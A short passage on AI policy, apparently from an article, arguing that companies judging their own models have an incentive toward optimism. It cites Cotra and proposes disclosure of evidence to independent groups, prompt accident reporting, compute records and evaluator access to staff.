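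The same uncertainty affects a company that judges its own model, and the company has more to gain from an optimistic answer. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. A law could require companies to publish more of their evidence, or at least show it to several independent groups who may disagree in public. Regulators can also enforce rules that depend less on unsettled science, such as reporting accidents promptly, keeping accurate computing records and letting evaluators talk to staff.
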